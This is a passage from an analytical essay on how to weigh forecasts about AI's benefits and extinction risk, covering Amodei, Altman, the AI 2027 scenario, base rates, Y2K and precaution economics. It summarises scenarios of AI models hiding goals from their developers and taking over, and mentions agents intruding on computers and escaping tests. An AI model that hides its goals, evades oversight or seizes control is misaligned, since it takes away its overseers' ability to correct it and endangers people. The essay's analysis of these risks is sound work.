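The forecast that lifespans will double depends on slowing ageing. Life expectancy nearly doubled in the twentieth century largely because fewer children died, as Amodei acknowledges, and that gain can't be repeated. The forecast also can't be confirmed by 2036, since someone born in 1950 won't turn 150 until 2100.

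The main practical objection is that patients don't benefit from a discovery until it has been through trials. Amodei answers that trials are slow mostly because most new drugs barely work, and that regulators approved the COVID vaccines in nine months. But COVID was spreading so fast that researchers soon had enough infections to compare vaccinated people with everyone else. A drug to prevent Alzheimer's disease might take many years to show a difference. Amodei hopes that better laboratory models and measures of ageing will shorten such trials, but researchers would have to show that those are reliable.

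Amodei's whole forecast also assumes that people keep control of the AI. Yudkowsky and Soares could accept everything he writes about how clever it would be and still expect everyone to die. They disagree with him mostly about whether people would keep control, a question he deliberately leaves out of his essay.

Dario Amodei turned to AI's risks in *The Adolescence of Technology*, published in January 2026. Kahn (2026), in *Anthropic CEO Dario Amodei’s 20,000-word essay on how AI ‘will test’ humanity*, recommends the essay more for its remedies than for its warnings. Amodei writes that it is unclear whether humanity is mature enough for the power it is about to get, according to SiliconANGLE's *Anthropic CEO warns humanity may not be ready for advanced AI* (2026). He also criticises "doomerism", which he thinks peaked in 2023 and 2024. The essay is darker than his earlier one but hardly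 a change of mind, since he had already written in 2024 that most people underestimate both the benefits and the risks. It is also less useful as a forecast, because AI could "test" humanity whether humanity passes or fails, so no outcome could prove him wrong.

Altman made bolder claims about the present, writing in *The Gentle Singularity* that "the takeoff has started" and that the least likely part of the work is already done. TechRadar's *We are past the event horizon* emphasizes how gradual he expects the change to feel. He concedes that whole classes of jobs will disappear, but expects people to grow richer and adapt.

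Altman's dated forecasts are easier to judge. He thought 2026 would probably bring AI that could find new insights, and it did. Todd notes that by October AI had solved hundreds of open problems in mathematics. For 2027, Altman forecast robots that can do real-world tasks. But being right about AI's insights is little evidence that ordinary people will share in the wealth he promises, because that depends on wages, taxes and who owns the machines.

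### A scenario with dates

*AI 2027* gives critics much more to check. Its lead author, Kokotajlo, had written a similar scenario in 2021 about the years up to 2026. Astral Codex Ten's *Introducing AI 2027* calls the 2021 scenario's first four years a somewhat garbled but basically reasonable history. The blog's author, Scott Alexander, helped write *AI 2027*. OpenAI later hired Kokotajlo, who left in 2024 and founded the AI Futures Project.

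In *AI 2027*, a leading American company uses AI to automate first its programming and then its research, so each new model arrives faster. The models develop their own goals during training and hide them. The company notices signs of this, and the story splits into two endings. In one, the company keeps racing a Chinese rival, people gradually hand the economy over to AI, and in 2030 the AI kills them. In the other, the company slows down and replaces the deceptive model with a safer one, and a small group of people ends up with enormous power.

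The authors have graded their own scenario, and Todd cites their finding that events have moved 70% to 90% as fast as in the story. That makes it one of the most accurate forecasts in his comparison. Its revenue forecast was too low. The largest AI company in the story was earning $38 billion a year by September 2026, when Anthropic was actually earning around $65 billion. The authors did worse on politics. They expected the Chinese government to merge the country's AI projects by mid-2026, and there is no sign that it has.

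They have also changed their dates several times. In AI Futures Project's *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (2026), Kokotajlo moved his median date for an "automated coder" from late 2029 to mid-2028. The update defines this as AI so useful that a company would rather lay off all its human software engineers than stop using it for programming. By November 2026 he was writing that the "intelligence explosion", in which AI rapidly improves itself, would happen in 2027 after all. In the project's update that month, all the authors thought that, barring a deliberate slowdown, AI that could replace the best human AI researchers would probably arrive in 2027. They gave a 35% to 65% chance that AI would beat top experts at virtually all tasks before 2028.

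Outsiders can examine only some of the evidence for this latest change. Four researchers from METR spent 11 weeks at Anthropic and concluded that its progress was very roughly twice as fast as in earlier years, mostly because of help from AI. But according to Mother Jones, Anthropic removed the most important data from the published report. OpenAI then released richer data about its own research and found only a small speed-up on a similar measure. A reader who trusts METR has some reason to expect faster progress, but less reason than the researchers who saw the data.

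The scenario has predicted AI's capabilities and revenue well so far, but that record doesn't cover the takeover, which depends on whether AI systems develop hidden goals, whether people notice, and what governments do. If progress had stalled in 2025, the takeover story would have looked much less likely, so it has survived one test it could have failed. Amodei and Altman's hopeful forecasts survived the same test, so we can't tell from fast progress whether they or the takeover story is right.

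### AI as a normal technology

Narayanan and Kapoor doubt predictions of both doom and utopia. They distinguish between what AI can do in a laboratory, the products companies build with it, and how quickly people change their work to use those products. Factories took about 40 years to benefit fully from electricity, partly because owners had to rebuild them around the new motors. Hospitals and banks have even more reason to move slowly, since mistakes there can be fatal or ruinous. Narayanan and Kapoor therefore expect AI to transform the economy over decades, which would give people time to find its faults.

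Amodei accepts most of these obstacles, and his essay lists things that more intelligence can't hurry, including experiments, missing data and the law. But he expects AI to find ways around many of them within a few years.

So far the economy looks much as Narayanan and Kapoor expected. Few people use AI intensively at work, and most companies report little effect on their staff numbers. But Todd reports that workers were using AI for 5.7% of work tasks by the end of 2025, more than the 4% most forecasters had predicted. Both figures are small enough to be consistent with Narayanan and Kapoor's theory. Amodei would also expect slow change in the early years, before powerful AI has had time to work, so evidence from the next five years will be more useful for judging between the two views than evidence from the last two years.

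Their more specific prediction, that AI would not do meaningfully better than trained people at forecasting world events, is now in question. AI systems have roughly caught up with superforecasters, which puts them close to the predicted limit but not yet past it. They also argued that companies would avoid poorly controlled AI because it makes too many mistakes to be profitable. In 2026, AI agents from three leading companies intruded on other people's computers while the industry's revenue kept growing. This is some evidence against the argument, although the intrusions were accidents during the companies' own tests, which is different from customers paying for an unreliable product.

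### Multiplying steps and adding routes

The arguments for doom and for utopia both have many steps, and a common objection is that all of them have to be right. Suppose an argument for doom has five steps. People build superhuman AI, it has dangerous goals, nobody fixes them, nobody stops it in time, and it wins. If each has an 80% chance once the earlier ones have happened, the chance of all five is

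0.8 × 0.8 × 0.8 × 0.8 × 0.8 ≈ 0.33

or 33%. Someone who finds every step likely should still think the conclusion unlikely.

Harms discusses the blogger Bentham's Bulldog, who used this method to criticise the book. The blogger gave the five steps chances of 90%, 30%, 30%, 40% and 80%, which multiply to 2.6%. Raising each of the three middle steps to 60% would give about 16%, six times as much. Moderate disagreements about several steps can produce very different overall probabilities.

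Arbital's *Multiple stage fallacy* describes how the method can mislead. In August 2015 the statistician Nate Silver listed six stages that Donald Trump had to pass to win the Republican nomination. Silver gave him at most a 50% chance at each, and so about 2% overall. By late March Trump had passed four of them. Silver's method then implied a 25% chance of passing the last two, while prediction markets gave Trump 75%, and he went on to win the nomination.

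But the steps are often related. A candidate who has survived four stages is probably stronger than he first looked, so he is more likely to pass the later ones. Similarly, if ordinary training fails to give AI good goals, that suggests the problem is hard and the next method is less likely to work too. In the extreme case, five steps with an 80% chance each either all happen or all fail, so the chance that all five happen is 80%, rather than the 33% given by multiplying their chances together.

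The remedy is to ask how likely each step is *given* that the earlier ones happened. Jeff Kaufman, in *Multiple Stage Fallacy?*, says he did this in an estimate that Yudkowsky had criticised, and he defends the method in general. Bentham's Bulldog also says he did it. Arbital warns that it is hard to do fully, because people who imagine a surprising success don't change their minds as much as people who see one. People also tend to avoid extreme probabilities, so a critic can make almost anything look improbable by dividing it into enough steps.

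The method can exaggerate danger just as easily. Harms imagines someone who reasons that humanity must survive AI in each of the next 100 years. Knowing nothing about 2093, this person gives humanity a 99% chance of surviving that year, and does the same for every other year. Multiplying these chances together implies a 63% chance of extinction, which comes almost entirely from the casual guess of 99%.

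There may also be more than one route to the same outcome. Bentham's Bulldog put the chance that people would use AI to cause a comparable disaster at about 8%. Adding his 2.6% for AI acting on its own gives about 10.6%, or slightly less if both could happen. Harms thinks there are further routes, such as people gradually losing influence as AI outcompetes them.

*Disjunctive arguments can be a reverse multiple-stage fallacy* points out that adding probabilities can also mislead. If a worried person lists 20 routes to disaster and gives each a 2% chance, the total is 40%. If the right figure for each is 0.2%, the total should be 4%. Few people can tell 2% from 0.2% by instinct, so a long list of routes is no more reliable than a long chain of steps.

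### Confident people and famous ones

Philip Tetlock's early research gives a reason to discount confident predictions in general. For *Expert Political Judgment* (2005), he collected tens of thousands of forecasts from 284 experts on politics and economics. On average, by Harford's account, the forecasts were barely better than random guesses. Tetlock used Isaiah Berlin's names for two styles of thinking. "Hedgehogs" explain most things with one big idea, while "foxes" draw on many ideas and change their minds more readily. Hedgehogs were more confident and less accurate than foxes, especially about the distant future of subjects they specialised in.

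The experts the media quoted most also tended to be less accurate. Journalists have reason to prefer guests with a simple theory and no doubts, and guests known for their certainty may find it hard to start expressing doubt in public.

Yudkowsky and Soares resemble Tetlock's hedgehogs, and so do Amodei and Altman. Amodei says the main explanation of intelligence is that simple training goals and lots of data produce it. Sceptics can be hedgehogs too. In July 2025 Eric Schmidt, who used to run Google, was one of the few people to predict AI's progress in mathematics, and Gary Marcus, a prominent critic of the AI industry, called his forecast "pure fantasy". Tetlock's findings therefore give readers no reason to prefer optimists to pessimists, or the reverse.

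Tetlock's findings may also apply less well to AI than to politics. The single theory that more computing power and data would keep making AI better has worked extremely well. People who relied on it, such as the leaders of AI companies, forecast recent progress better than superforecasters, whose habits are much more like a fox's. Tetlock's result is an average over many experts with different theories, and occasionally a hedgehog's theory is right.

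Confidence is a good reason to check a person's record. If events that a commentator calls 95% certain happen only 70% of the time, readers should treat her next 95% prediction as about 70% likely. Yudkowsky's record is mixed. Shariatmadari (2025) recalls in *If Anyone Builds it, Everyone Dies review* that Yudkowsky once said nanotechnology would destroy humanity by 2010 at the latest. Bensinger reports that Yudkowsky also won a bet about AI's progress in mathematics against Paul Christiano, who had expected slower progress.

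Neither result is about whether training gives AI dangerous goals. Shariatmadari points out that a person can be overconfident and inconsistent, constantly predict disaster, and still be right. The failed prediction about nanotechnology is a good reason to distrust Yudkowsky's dates, but it doesn't weaken his argument about training, which would be just as strong or weak if it came from someone who had never made a forecast.

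## How to judge claims that cannot yet be checked

It is unclear how to use a forecast of human extinction from AI if nobody can check it and the forecaster's past mistakes can't settle the question. Narayanan and Kapoor (2024), in *AI existential risk probabilities are too unreliable to inform policy*, think governments should ignore such forecasts. They object to a government restricting what people may do because of a probability it can't justify to those people, but they don't object to forecasts made for research or private decisions.

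### Three ways to defend a probability

A forecaster could try to convince a sceptic by counting similar past cases, as an insurer does when it estimates a driver's risk from the accidents of similar drivers. Choosing a different set of drivers might change the estimate by 20%. AI has no comparable set of past cases. Forecasters have tried using animal extinctions, the industrial revolution and accidents that killed many people, but Narayanan and Kapoor think none of these is any guide to whether people will build superintelligent AI or lose control of it.

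An accepted theory can help people estimate the risk of an event that nobody has recorded. Nobody has recorded an asteroid causing a global catastrophe, but astronomers have observed thousands of small impacts and can estimate from them how often large ones happen. Physicists can estimate, partly from nuclear tests, how big an impact would have to be to raise enough dust to ruin harvests worldwide. There is no similarly accepted theory of how AI will develop or how governments will respond to it.

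Without past cases or a theory to draw on, a forecaster can only ask people to trust her judgement. Narayanan and Kapoor call the resulting probabilities "feelings dressed up as numbers". These probabilities also vary widely. In the 2022 tournament, a quarter of the AI experts put the chance of extinction from AI by 2100 at 12% or more, and another quarter put it at 0.25% or less. Participants' accuracy on short-run questions was unrelated to their views on the risk, so it didn't help in choosing between these estimates.

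Narayanan and Kapoor add that even a very long track record would not reveal that a forecaster exaggerates rare dangers. They imagine one forecaster who always gives the true probability and another who does the same but never goes below 1%, even for a one-in-a-million event. If the true probabilities are spread evenly from 0 to 100%, the two differ on only one question in a hundred, and then only slightly. Each would have to answer around 100 million questions under one widely used scoring rule, or around a trillion under the Brier score, for the more accurate forecaster to have a 95% chance of scoring better.

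These figures are so large partly because the two forecasters answer different questions, so luck hides the small difference in skill. If both answered the same questions, all about events with a true probability below 1%, roughly a thousand questions would be enough. Researchers could therefore identify a forecaster who habitually exaggerates, but only with questions about things like dam failures and rare diseases, and someone could be excellent at those and still be wrong about AI.

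### What ten quiet years would show

Suppose a pessimist gives an AI catastrophe a 1% chance each year, an optimist gives it 0.1%, and ten years pass without one. The pessimist thought the chance of ten quiet years was 0.99¹⁰, or about 90.4%. The optimist thought it was 0.999¹⁰, or about 99.0%. The quiet decade therefore favours the optimist by

0.9900 / 0.9044 ≈ 1.09

to 1. Someone who had thought the two equally likely to be right should now be 52% confident in the optimist. It would take about 254 quiet years to favour the optimist by ten to one.

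A catastrophe in any one year would immediately favour the pessimist by ten to one. But if the catastrophe were extinction, nobody would be left to score the forecast, so people can only ever observe evidence for the optimist, and it builds up very slowly. Ten years without extinction would count heavily only against a forecaster who had given it a very high probability. A forecaster who had put it at 50% every year, for example, would have given humanity about a one in a thousand chance of surviving the decade.

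### Deciding without a good number

Governments have to decide what to do about AI even if nobody can give them a reliable probability. In *Ezra Karger on what superforecasters and experts think about existential risks*, Karger, one of the tournament's researchers, points out that decision-makers already rely on forecasts, usually without stating them. A minister who leaves AI companies alone is acting as if the danger is small compared with the benefits. If she states a probability, others can see where they disagree with her. Researchers can also track how such estimates change, as they have long done with expectations of inflation. Karger concedes that nobody knows how to get people to estimate very small probabilities well, so the tournament's figures could be too high or too low.

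Narayanan and Kapoor make an implicit forecast of their own when they write that restricting AI development would probably increase the risk of extinction. Aryeh Englander, a reader of their newsletter AI Snake Oil, asked how they could know that if the risk is so uncertain. Narayanan and Kapoor want policies that do some good even if the danger is negligible. Englander agrees, but thinks the policies should also do some good if the danger is high. This seems right, because being unsure how large a danger is doesn't justify planning only for the case where it is small.

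The same two critics, Narayanan and Kapoor, have a better point about how people use the numbers. Lina Khan, when she chaired the US Federal Trade Commission, called herself a techno-optimist because she put her P(doom) at only 15%. Narayanan and Kapoor would save that label for someone whose figure was about a thousand times lower. But the example also supports stating numbers. If Khan had only called herself an optimist, her listeners would probably have assumed she thought the danger was tiny.

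A useful forecast also has to include its assumptions about precautions. One reader of their essay gives the example of an asteroid heading for Earth. People would probably try to deflect it, so a forecast that allows for this could put the risk very low. Somebody would still need to prepare, because the risk is low only if they do. Some of the low estimates for AI may similarly depend on governments stepping in, and a politician who cites such an estimate as a reason not to step in has misunderstood it. The MIT study of 24 risks avoided this problem by asking for estimates both with and without new precautions.

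### Famines, computers and the ozone layer

Many people dismiss warnings about AI because earlier predictions of disaster failed. They often cite the biologist Paul Ehrlich, who predicted in *The Population Bomb* (1968) that hundreds of millions of people would starve to death in the 1970s. Famines in that decade killed a few million. Harvests grew faster than the population, largely because plant breeders had developed better wheat and rice. Ehrlich can't claim that his warning prevented the disaster, because he had written that no emergency programme would prevent the deaths.

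In 1980 the economist Julian Simon bet Ehrlich that five metals would become cheaper over the next ten years, after adjusting for inflation. All five did, and Ehrlich sent him a cheque for $576.07. This famous bet is weak evidence against Ehrlich's theory, because metal prices rise and fall with recessions and new mines, and he would have won over many other ten-year periods in the twentieth century. The fact that the famines he predicted didn't happen is much stronger evidence.

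It is harder to say whether the year-2000 computer bug was a false alarm. Programmers had long saved memory by storing years as two digits, so a computer might read 2000 as 1900. Companies and governments spent as much as $500 billion on repairs, and very little went wrong. The International Y2K Cooperation Center (2000), which had coordinated the work across countries, said the bug would have seriously disrupted daily life if nobody had fixed it. Quiggin (2005) argues in *The Y2K scare* that most of the money was wasted.

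Quiggin's best evidence comes from places that did little to prepare. Italy's official Y2K body first met in February 1999, and Italians repaired only their critical systems. Britain's Taskforce 2000 advised travellers to stay away from Italy around the new year, but little went wrong there. Small businesses that had made no repairs also reopened with few problems. Quiggin thinks there was already enough evidence by the middle of 1999. Consultants had expected 35% of the failures to occur that year, as organisations began their 2000 accounts, but no critical system had failed.

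Defenders of the repairs reply that Italy was not a fair test. According to The Conversation's *If you think the millennium bug was a hoax*, software companies sent their fixes around the world, so the people who prepared also protected those who didn't. Some failures also went unreported. In Deseret News' *Bennett disbands panel on Y2K bug*, the senator who led the American inquiry says that many people abroad were too embarrassed to mention theirs. Quiggin answers that experts had said workers must check huge numbers of individual devices, and a patch from elsewhere could not do that for them. He also asks why Australia didn't wait and copy the fixes, as Italy supposedly had. His second argument is weak because there would have been nothing to copy if every country had waited. Most likely, some repairs prevented real trouble and a great many were unnecessary.

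Quiggin explains that officials overspent because managers could credit the repairs if nothing happened, but would be blamed for any failure if they hadn't paid for them. Similarly, if an AI company spends heavily on safety and has no disaster, it could credit that spending, and its critics could just as easily say there had never been any danger.

Scientists avoided this kind of argument over the ozone layer because they could measure the damage. In 1974 chemists warned that gases used in spray cans and refrigerators would destroy ozone high in the atmosphere. British researchers reported in 1985 that a hole had opened over Antarctica, governments agreed two years later to cut the gases, and the layer later began to recover. Someone who knew only that the disaster never arrived might think the warning was as mistaken as Ehrlich's prediction of famines. If AI companies take precautions and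 no catastrophe follows, there will be no country without those precautions to compare with, and perhaps no measured damage to show that the danger was real.

### How the comparison decides the answer

*Categorizing Mistaken False Positives in Regulation of Human and Environmental Health* (Hansen, Krayer von Krauss and Tickner, 2007) reviewed 88 cases that critics had described as false alarms, to find out how often precautions turn out to be unnecessary. It accepted only four as false alarms: an American swine flu programme in 1976, warning labels on the sweetener saccharin, limits on treating food with radiation, and a decision to plant extra maize in case a crop disease returned. The following counts come from the list of cases in *The precautionary principle and false alarms* (Hansen and Tickner).

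| Verdict on the alleged false alarm | Cases |
|---|---|
| The danger was real | 28 |
| Scientists haven't settled the question | 32 |
| Governments never acted on the warning | 11 |
| Critics looked at only part of the danger | 7 |
| Reducing the danger could create another one | 6 |
| It was a false alarm | 4 |

The four false alarms make up less than 5% of the 88 cases, but 32 cases are unsettled. If we count only the 28 real dangers and the four false alarms, the share of false alarms is 12.5%. If all the unsettled dangers turned out to be harmless, the share would be 36 out of 64, or 56%. The review also leaves out any warning that governments ignored, so its four false alarms don't include the false claim that the measles, mumps and rubella vaccine causes autism.

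Cox (2007), in *Regulatory False Positives*, objects that Hansen and colleagues called some dangers real when nobody had shown any harm, relying, for example, on assumptions about how much contaminated soil children swallow. Hansen and colleagues called something a false alarm only if they were at least 67% confident that it was harmless, which is often difficult to prove. All 88 cases also came from people complaining about overregulation, so none of these percentages is a base rate for warnings in general. The review does show that critics' lists of false alarms are unreliable, since they included the ozone layer, acid rain and lung cancer from second-hand smoke.

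The same difficulty affects any base rate for AI. A sceptic may choose "predictions of the end of the world" as the comparison class and point out that none has come true. That proves less than it seems to, because nobody would be left to record a prediction that had. A worried person may instead choose large mammals that encountered humans, as the concerned forecasters did in 2023. The problem also arises outside AI. Narayanan and Kapoor quote Philip Tetlock on whether Greece would leave the euro, which a forecaster could compare with failed negotiations, countries leaving treaties or forced changes of currency.

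One way to judge a warning is to ask why past warnings succeeded or failed. Ehrlich went wrong mainly by assuming that farmers and scientists couldn't adapt in time, and a forecast about AI that allows for no human response deserves suspicion for the same reason. The chemists were right about ozone because they understood the mechanism, and others then measured the damage. Warnings about AI fall somewhere between these two cases. People can document that AI agents have escaped tests and broken into companies, but nobody has observed an AI system with anything like the power to kill everyone.

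### Choosing between experts who disagree

In the December 2024 survey of AI researchers, a quarter put the chance of extinction or similarly severe disempowerment at 1% or less, and a quarter put it at 25% or more. The writer Richard Hanania argued in 2026 that an outsider can usually trust experts when they agree, but that AI researchers can't agree on anything. This exaggerates their disagreement a little, because about three-quarters of them gave at least 1%, so most agreed that the danger was not negligible.

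In *Experts*, the philosopher Alvin Goldman (2001) lists five kinds of evidence a layperson can use to choose between experts: their arguments, how many other experts agree with them, their credentials, their interests and their track records.

**Arguments.** A layperson can't check most of what experts say to each other, but she can watch how they argue. If one expert answers every objection and the other keeps changing the subject, that is some evidence that the first knows more. Goldman warns that quick, polished answers may show only that someone is a good debater. This test doesn't settle much about AI, since MIRI's researchers and their critics have both replied to each other in detail. A layperson can still check some of the reasoning herself. For example, she can notice without understanding AI training that a conclusion may be unlikely if it requires five steps to all hold, even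 when each step is likely.

Agreement among experts should add weight to a claim only if they reached their opinions at least partly on their own. Suppose an expert is twice as likely to call AI dangerous if it is dangerous as if it isn't. Someone who thinks there is a 50% chance that AI is dangerous should raise that to 67% after hearing her say it is. A second, equally reliable expert who investigated independently and agrees should raise it to 80%. Experts who simply repeat whatever the first one says should leave it at 67%, no matter how many there are.

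Many people who work on AI safety have read the same books and learned from one another, so their agreement is weaker evidence than it would be if they had reached their views independently. The same is true of optimists who trained together and work for the same few companies. *But experts don't all agree about the risks*, a page on the website for Yudkowsky and Soares's book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, presents disagreement among experts as a sign that AI is an immature field. It contrasts this with how readily the builders of the atomic bomb would have agreed that nuclear war could be a catastrophe. Disagreement is a reason to doubt that anyone fully understands AI, but we would expect plenty of it whether the danger was large or small.

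**Credentials.** A doctorate in AI shows that other experts judged someone competent at AI research, which is a different skill from assessing AI's dangers. *Why do Experts Disagree on Existential Risk and P(doom)?* (2025) reports a survey in which only 21% of AI experts had heard of "instrumental convergence", the idea that AI systems with very different goals would tend to pursue some of the same means, such as avoiding being switched off. The least concerned experts were the least familiar with such ideas. Some of them may be unconcerned because they haven't met the arguments. But people who already find a danger plausible are also more likely to read about it, just as believers in astrology know more of its vocabulary than astronomers do.

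**Interests.** Goldman cites an analysis of cancer drug studies in which 38% of those funded by non-profits reached unfavourable conclusions, compared with 5% of those funded by drug companies. AI companies have obvious reasons to reassure people and less obvious reasons to alarm them. Critics of AI have books to sell and organisations to fund. Even Hanania's article carries an advertisement for Mechanize, an AI company that was hiring engineers. Goldman thinks a bias is hardest for outsiders to detect when a whole field shares it, because the other experts they might consult have it too. When a source has an interest in a claim, readers have reason to look for confirmation elsewhere, but the claim may still be true.

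**Track records.** Goldman thinks track records may be the best evidence of all. An ordinary person can't work out whether there will be an eclipse over Santa Fe on a given day in 2130, but anyone there that day will see whether the astronomers were right. After enough correct predictions, people can trust astronomers without learning any astronomy. Forecasts of AI's abilities can be checked the same way, but nobody has a comparable record on whether AI will permanently escape human control.

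These tests give a layperson some reason to distrust anyone who is nearly certain in either direction, because the arguments remain in dispute and no one has the right kind of track record. The tests don't give her a probability, but she may not need a precise one. A reader who commented on Hanania's article thought that a 2% and a 17% chance of extinction would call for much the same policies.

### When a small chance justifies precaution

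That reader is right about some policies and wrong about others, because the answer depends on what a precaution costs and how much it helps. A precaution is worth taking, on average, if

(reduction in probability) × (loss from the disaster) > (cost of the precaution)

Suppose a disaster would cost $10 trillion and a programme of independent tests would cost $5 billion. The tests pay for themselves if they lower the probability of disaster by more than 0.05 percentage points. Lowering it from 1% to 0.8% would save an average of $20 billion, while lowering it from 10% to 9.99% would save only $1 billion. The tests are therefore worth buying in the first case but not in the second, even though the danger is greater in the second, because their value depends on how much they lower the probability of disaster.

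A rough range is often enough to decide on a cheap precaution. Suppose informed people put the chance of a $10 trillion AI disaster anywhere between 1% and 25%. Cheap tests that removed a tenth of the danger would be worth buying at either end of that range. A long halt to AI development that cost $500 billion and removed half of the danger would save an average of $1.25 trillion if the chance were 25%, but only $50 billion if it were 1%. Narayanan and Kapoor's objection therefore applies much more strongly to a long halt than to testing.

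Delay can also cost lives. Suppose AI will eventually save five million lives a year through better medicine, so that a one-year delay costs five million lives. Extinction would kill about eight billion people. Counting only people alive now, the delay saves lives on average if it lowers the chance of extinction by more than

5 million / 8 billion ≈ 0.06 percentage points

Someone who accepts the superforecasters' estimate of a 0.38% chance of extinction, and thinks a year's delay would halve it, should favour the delay, because it would save about 15 million lives on average and lose five million. Someone who puts the chance at 10% but thinks the delay would only lower it to 9.98% should oppose the delay, because it would save just 1.6 million lives on average and still lose five million. If the delay also let a more reckless company or country take the lead, and this raised the chance of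 extinction by 0.1 percentage points, another eight million lives would be lost on average.

The swine flu programme, one of the four accepted false alarms, shows that a reasonable precaution can turn out badly. Early in 1976 a virus resembling the deadly flu of 1918 infected soldiers at an American army base and killed one of them. President Ford asked for $135 million to vaccinate the whole country. The 1968 flu pandemic had cost the United States about $3.9 billion, so vaccination that could prevent a similar loss was worth the money if the chance of a pandemic was above 3.5%. The advisers had good reason to think it was higher, because every new strain they knew of had caused a major epidemic.

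The pandemic never came. About 40 million people had the vaccine, and a rare nerve disease was more common among them than among other Americans. Including lawsuits, the programme cost around $225 million, which would raise the break-even probability to nearly 6%. Hansen and Tickner report that one adviser had suggested making the vaccine but storing it until the danger was clearer, while others worried that it would then take too long to distribute. A government could similarly prepare ways to halt AI development quickly, such as data-centre inspections, and use them only if models failed agreed safety tests. Like storing the vaccine, this works only if the warning comes early enough.

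Counting future generations makes the calculation much more sensitive to the risk forecast. Clancy (2024), in *The Returns to Science In the Presence of Technological Risks*, asked whether faster science is worth the danger that someone will use it to engineer a deadly virus. He found that, leaving out the end of civilisation, the benefits outweigh the harms unless the new dangers kill more than about 0.15% of people each year, which is well above what the tournament's participants expected. Once he included extinction, the answer depended on whose forecast he used, because he estimated that the experts' annual risk was 140 times the superforecasters'. In one version of his model, the experts' figures imply that anyone who values the future at more than 100 years of present human welfare should not want science to speed up. A person using the superforecasters' figures would have to value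 the future enormously to reach the same conclusion.

Some people treat extinction as infinitely bad because it would prevent every life that might follow. Narayanan and Kapoor compare this to Pascal's wager, the argument that even a tiny chance of eternal happiness is reason enough to believe in God. Weighing harms by their probability can't help us choose a policy if one of the harms is infinite. Slowing AI down might prevent extinction, but it might also delay a vaccine that would have stopped an extinction-level plague. Even a tiny chance of either outcome would justify any sacrifice, so the calculation supports both slowing AI down and not slowing it down.
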